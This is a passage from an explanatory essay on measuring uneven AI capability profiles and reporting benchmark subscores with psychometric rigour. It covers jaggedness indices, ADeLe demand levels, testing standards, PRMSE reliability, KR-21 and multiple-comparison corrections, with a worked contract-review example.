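Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, keep unevenness separate from overall ability. They subtract the human average from a model's score on each task and divide by the human standard deviation. They limit the result, $z_i$, to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one superhuman score can't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's results across $N$ tasks:

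$$J=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)^2}$$

A model that is equally bad at everything has a $J$ of 0, so the index is meaningful only alongside the average $\bar z$. Morris and colleagues illustrate it with two benchmarks, AIME 2025 for mathematics and ARC-AGI-1 for visual reasoning:

| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | Jaggedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
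| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini seems to have become smoother as well as better. But AIME is a competition for strong mathematics students, so its human average comes from what Morris and colleagues call experts. Ordinary adults would do much worse. If both models reached the limit of 3 when compared with ordinary adults, their jaggedness would be 2.01 and 1.27. The index would still fall, but its size depends heavily on which people supply the norms.

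Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people are jagged too, and their baseline is an average over many people. If scores on the two tests followed a normal distribution and correlated at 0.5 among people, about 7% of individuals would have a gap at least as large as Gemini 3 Pro's. Publishing the distribution of $J$ for individual people would show whether a model's unevenness is unusual. Measurement error also raises $J$, so short tests can make any test-taker look jagged.

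### Percentiles among adults

Burnell and colleagues' plan would supply better norms. They list ten faculties of their own, including attention, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition. They don't count speed as a separate faculty, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections.

Under the plan, evaluators first give an AI system several kinds of private, independently checked tasks for each faculty. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they report the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty, along with the uncertainty caused by randomness, poor tasks and tasks that measure the wrong thing.

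This would reveal a shared weakness and give it a clear meaning. But scoring above the human median in all ten faculties is a stricter standard than it sounds. If people's scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, only one person in 11 would meet it. A system could therefore fall below the median in one faculty and still have a better-rounded profile than most people.

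The profiles in the proposal are hypothetical, and Burnell and colleagues say existing benchmarks have large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a public contest to design tests for five of the abilities. Evaluators can't use the plan to show where any particular model stands until they have collected both the tasks and the human scores.

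### Defining ability by what a task demands

ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels) rates tasks instead of comparing test-takers. Its rubrics define levels of demand for 18 abilities, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of various sciences. A task might demand a high level of reasoning but very little scientific knowledge. A model's success rate at each level then shows how demanding a task it can handle. One measure is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

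This scale stays the same when the pool of models changes. If every model failed tasks above level 2 in some ability, all of them would score low in it, even though those scores would be useless for ranking them. The rubrics can also show that a benchmark is mislabeled. The ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks are meant to measure with the abilities their questions require, and gave nine of them a validity score of 0%.

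The team tested the profiles by predicting which questions 15 models would answer correctly. For new questions from familiar tasks, the AUC averaged 0.82 and ranged from 0.78 to 0.88. For unfamiliar tasks, it averaged 0.80 and ranged from 0.73 to 0.85. The small drop is good evidence that the demand levels describe sources of difficulty that different tasks share.

It is weaker evidence that each model has its own strengths and weaknesses because, as with the 35 mathematics skills, the predictions could succeed mainly by identifying questions that are hard for every model. An evaluator looking for shared weaknesses, however, needs to identify those questions.

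The 15 models are also old, with GPT-4o and o1 among the strongest, and the team is calling for a new version. The team reports that the initial choice of abilities matters little as long as researchers check how well the resulting profile predicts performance. Researchers could check the ten-domain profiles the same way, by using a model's domain scores to predict which new tasks it will fail.

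## What to report with a subscore

The HarmBench audit and *SkillEval* gave no reliabilities for their subscores, and the published ten-domain AGI scores have no error bars. Readers therefore have to guess how much of each profile would reappear with new questions. Schools and licensing boards have professional rules meant to prevent this.

### The testing standards

The American associations for education researchers (AERA), psychologists (APA) and testing specialists (NCME) jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Sinharay and colleagues explain that, under the 1999 edition, a testing program should report a person's score only after establishing that it is valid, comparable and reliable (Standard 5.12). If a test has several scores, the program should also show that they are distinct (Standard 1.12). Sinharay and colleagues don't consider this too demanding,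 since a wrong subscore can send people into expensive remedial work they don't need.

The 2014 edition keeps these requirements under different numbers. *Methods for Examining the Psychometric Quality of Subscores* (Wedman and Lyrén, 2015) quotes Standard 1.14, under which a program that suggests how to interpret a subscore should provide a rationale and relevant evidence. According to the comment on that standard, developers should demonstrate "the distinctiveness and reliability of the separate scores". Under Standard 2.3, programs should provide reliability estimates for every total score and subscore that people are meant to interpret.

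Two other rules in the 2014 edition also suit AI profiles well. Under Standard 2.4, a report that claims a difference between two scores, such as "better at mathematics than at coding", should give the reliability of that difference. In the running example, the difference had a reliability of only 0.38, although each subscore had a reliability of 0.75. Under Standard 2.12, a report should give reliability separately for each school grade, because scores rise steadily from grade to grade and pooling the grades inflates the figure. Pooling several generations of AI models also inflates it.

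The 2014 edition of the Standards is still current. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) named the people who would revise it, and NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) scheduled an April 10, 2026 session on the "Foundations" chapters, which include validity and reliability. The Standards are about testing people, so AI developers have no professional duty to follow them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is drafting a framework for building AI evaluations, and similar rules for AI could go into it. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the public could comment on the draft until October 6, 2026.

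### Common practice in AI benchmarks

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. The experts recorded 363 benchmarks with scores for subsets of the task and 91 without. The paper doesn't explain why these add up to 454 rather than 445, but about four in five benchmarks have subscores using either total. That share is approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed on whether there were subscores only 71% of the time. It also includes benchmarks whose subsets are based on difficulty, which aren't skills.

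Only 16.0% of the benchmarks, about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even if all 71 had subscores, about 290 of the 363 benchmarks with subscores would still lack such analysis. The review didn't cover benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and practice may have improved since 2024.

In their checklist for benchmark developers, Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each component of an ability separately. For example, GSM8K's school mathematics problems require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each a problem demands, much as ADeLe does. They also recommend justifying the sample size, giving uncertainty estimates for all primary scores, keeping some questions private and analyzing models' errors.

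This is good advice, but a developer could complete the checklist by publishing a score for every component without checking whether those scores are distinct. "Primary scores" could also mean only the totals, which would leave the subscores without error bars.

### A subscore report, step by step

Suppose a law firm wants a model to review contracts and finds a benchmark with 100 questions on coding, 100 on data analysis and 40 on contract review.

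The report should start with the decision the subscore will inform, because that determines which figures matter. The firm wants to rank current models on contract review, so it needs to know how reliable the contract subscore is among them. If the firm had already chosen a model and wanted to know whether contracts were the model's weak point, it would need to know how reliable the differences between the model's subscores are.

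*How Are Subscores Reported?* points out that percentages don't show the number of questions, so the report should give both. It should also mention any overlap between questions, such as ten about the same contract. The report should describe the pool of models too, because including old and very small models would make the subscores look more reliable and more alike. The pool here has 60 models released in the past year, one from each model family.

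The report then gives each reliability and the method behind it, in this case Cronbach's alpha from one run per question. The disattenuated correlations are 0.95 between coding and data analysis, 0.50 between coding and contracts, and 0.55 between data analysis and contracts. With the standard deviations (10 questions for coding, 10 for data analysis and 5 for contracts), these are enough to calculate the PRMSEs. The brackets contain 95% intervals:

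| Category | Questions | PRMSE of the subscore (its reliability) | PRMSE of the total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 0.85 (0.79 to 0.90) | 0.86 (0.79 to 0.93) | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) |
| Data analysis | 100 | 0.84 (0.78 to 0.89) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.94) | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) |
| Contract review | 40 | 0.75 (0.65 to 0.83) | 0.42 (0.19 to 0.64) | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.55) |

The contract review subscore is based on the fewest items and is the least reliable, but it is the only one that clearly adds value over the total score. Someone ranking models on coding could use the total just as well.

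An evaluator can get such intervals by drawing 60 models at random from the pool, allowing repeats, a few thousand times and recalculating both PRMSEs and their difference each time. The interval for the difference is the one to use when comparing the PRMSEs, because both come from the same models and their errors are related.

Naming the method matters because different methods can give different results. Wedman and Lyrén applied seven methods to a college admissions test with more than 40,000 test-takers per form. The two section scores were good enough by all seven methods, but the number of shorter subtests that were good enough ranged from almost all to none. Wedman and Lyrén recommend Haberman's method and Brennan's equivalent index.

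The firm also needs to know how precise one model's score is. A reliability of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 5 questions give a standard error of 2.5 questions, or about 3.5 for the difference between two models. So two models must differ by about seven questions out of 40 before the firm can be fairly confident that the higher scorer is better. If the top five models are within four questions of each other, price may be a better basis for choosing among them.

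If a language model scores the answers, the report should state that model's version, instructions and settings, and how closely its scores matched lawyers' scores on a sample of answers. The report should also give the settings of the models being tested, including tools and reasoning effort.

As a last step, the evaluator writes 40 new contract questions, gives them to the same models, and checks whether the old contract score or the old total better predicts the new contract score. If the table is right, the old contract score should correlate with the new one at about 0.75, and the old total at about 0.56. A much lower correlation for the old contract score could mean that the old questions had leaked into training data, which alpha can't detect.

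Few buyers will read all this. *Reporting Scores and Other Results* (Zenisky, O'Donnell and Hambleton, 2025) includes the advice that readers should be able to understand the main result within ten seconds. It also recommends checking that readers understand a report, since people don't always understand the parts they like. A separate guide can hold the technical figures and list interpretations that the scores don't support. The front page could say that the contract score is usable for ranking current models, that gaps of fewer than seven questions are unclear, and that the coding and data analysis scores add little to the total.

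Some reports include an error band around each subscore and a note to treat overlapping bands as similar performance. This rule is cautious. If two scores have independent errors and the same standard error, a gap of 2.8 standard errors is significant, but their 95% bands overlap until the gap reaches 3.9.

### What to do when a subscore fails

The simplest remedy is to merge categories. Sinharay and colleagues give the example of combining "Physics: theory" and "Physics: applications" into "Physics". In the invented benchmark, coding and data analysis would become one technical subscore with 200 questions and a reliability of 0.91. The total has a PRMSE of 0.89, so the merged subscore narrowly passes, but its label is less specific.

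Writing more questions helps if the category is distinct but has too few questions. By Brennan's formula, data analysis would need about 138 questions instead of 100 to match the total. Adding the extra questions would be a poor use of money, because data analysis overlaps heavily with coding.

A developer who wants to separate two such skills has to change the questions. Sinharay and colleagues recommend evidence-centered design, in which developers decide what they want to claim about test-takers, then what evidence would support the claim, and then write the questions. They also quote a warning from other test designers not to "try to extract something that is not there", however sophisticated the statistical model.

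An augmented subscore still measures one category but also uses information from the rest of the test. Wedman and Lyrén cite a rule that augmentation should close at least 10% of the gap between the better of the two ordinary PRMSEs and 1. Augmentation would raise the PRMSE to 0.89 for both coding and data analysis. The rule requires 0.874 for coding and 0.891 for data analysis, so both qualify, though data analysis barely does. The report should still include the raw scores for anyone looking for exceptions.

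The remaining option is to drop the subscore and explain the total with examples. In scale anchoring, the evaluator describes what test-takers at different total scores can usually do. In item mapping, the evaluator uses actual questions to illustrate particular scores. An evaluator might pick questions that at least two thirds of models at one level answer correctly, but fewer than half at the level below. A buyer could then see that models with around 150 points usually find an error in a spreadsheet but seldom trace a bug through several files. The evaluator can explain the score this way without claiming that any model has an unusual profile.

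### Few models and missing data

An evaluator will probably have fewer than 60 unrelated current models. With 15, the intervals would be about twice as wide, and even the contract subscore's advantage of 0.33 could be due to chance. Adding related models helps less than adding unrelated ones. If 60 models come from 15 families of four, and scores within a family correlate at 0.8, they provide roughly as much information as 20 unrelated models. The evaluator should then draw whole families, rather than individual models, when calculating the intervals.

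The Educational Testing Service leaves the comparison range off score reports for Praxis, a group of US teacher certification tests, if a category has fewer than eight questions or fewer than 30 people took that form of the test. It also advises against using category scores to make decisions without carefully considering how imprecise they are.

Many developers publish category scores but no answers to individual questions, so outsiders can't calculate alpha. They can still get a cautious estimate from the Kuder-Richardson formula 21, which works for questions marked right or wrong:

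$$\rho\approx\frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{M(K-M)}{K\,V}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of questions, $M$ is the models' average score and $V$ is the variance of their scores. If the models average 28 of the 40 contract questions, the result is

$$\frac{40}{39}\left(1-\frac{28\times12}{40\times25}\right)=0.68$$

This estimate is lower than alpha's 0.75 because the formula treats all questions as equally hard. Readers can run a rough version of Haberman's test by combining the estimate with the correlations between category scores, which anyone can calculate from the published scores.

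Developers who keep their questions private to avoid leaks could still release a table of passes and failures that identifies each question only by number. Readers could compute alpha and the intervals from that table.

### Many categories compared at once

A profile with 20 categories gives chance 20 opportunities to produce a weakness. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% in every category, and a developer tests each for a significant difference at the usual 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

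$$1-0.95^{20}=0.64$$

For ten such models, the developer should expect about ten false alarms.

Singling out the lowest subscore can make noise look like a weakness. If a model's true accuracy is 70% in each of 20 categories, and each category has 30 questions, each subscore has a standard error of 8.4 points. The lowest of the 20 will average about 54%, which is 16 points below the model's true accuracy in that category.

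The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With 20 categories, each is tested at 0.25%, so a gap has to be about three standard errors instead of two to count as significant. This suits a developer or regulator who wants to publish a claim about a specific weakness, but it misses many real weaknesses.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged categories. The developer calculates a p-value for each category, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no true difference, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. To keep the expected share below 10% with 20 categories, the developer finds the last p-value that is no larger than its position in the list times 0.5%, then flags that category and all those before it. If the fourth p-value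 is 1.8% and all later ones are above their limits, the developer flags the first four categories as weak, because 1.8% is below 4 × 0.5% = 2%.

Whichever method the developer uses, the report should say how many categories and models it compared, because a reader who sees only one striking weakness can't correct for the number of comparisons.

### Noisy subscores as cheap leads

Developers may object that they don't need this much proof, because they use a profile to decide what to investigate next and a wrong guess wastes an afternoon. The 2014 edition of the Standards partly supports them, since it accepts lower reliability when other information will corroborate a decision or an early mistake is easy to correct.

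Retesting only the flagged categories also takes fewer questions than testing every category at length. Suppose that four of the 20 categories have a true accuracy of 55% and the other 16 have a true accuracy of 70%. If the developer flags any category with 16 or fewer correct answers out of 30, it will flag, on average, about two of the four weak categories and fewer than one of the others. The first round uses 600 questions, and testing three flagged categories with 100 new questions each brings the total to 900. Giving all 20 categories 100 questions from the start would take 2,000.

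The follow-up has to use new questions, because rerunning the original 30 wouldn't correct an unlucky selection. The developer should also read the failed answers, as Bean and colleagues recommend, because an apparent weakness in geometry may be trouble with the answer format.

The original score is also a bad baseline for measuring improvement. A category that scored 54% by bad luck will score about 70% on new questions even if the developer does nothing, so any training in between will seem to have worked. A fairer comparison uses the follow-up score as the baseline and tests the model on a third set of questions after training.

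The two weak categories that the screen missed are a bigger problem for safety than for product development. A developer can fix a missed weakness in geometry later, but a missed weakness in refusing weapons requests may cause harm before it is fixed. For categories like the latter, it makes sense to skip the screen and write all 100 questions from the start. The screen uses only 30 questions per category, so a developer shouldn't present an unflagged category to customers or regulators as a strength.
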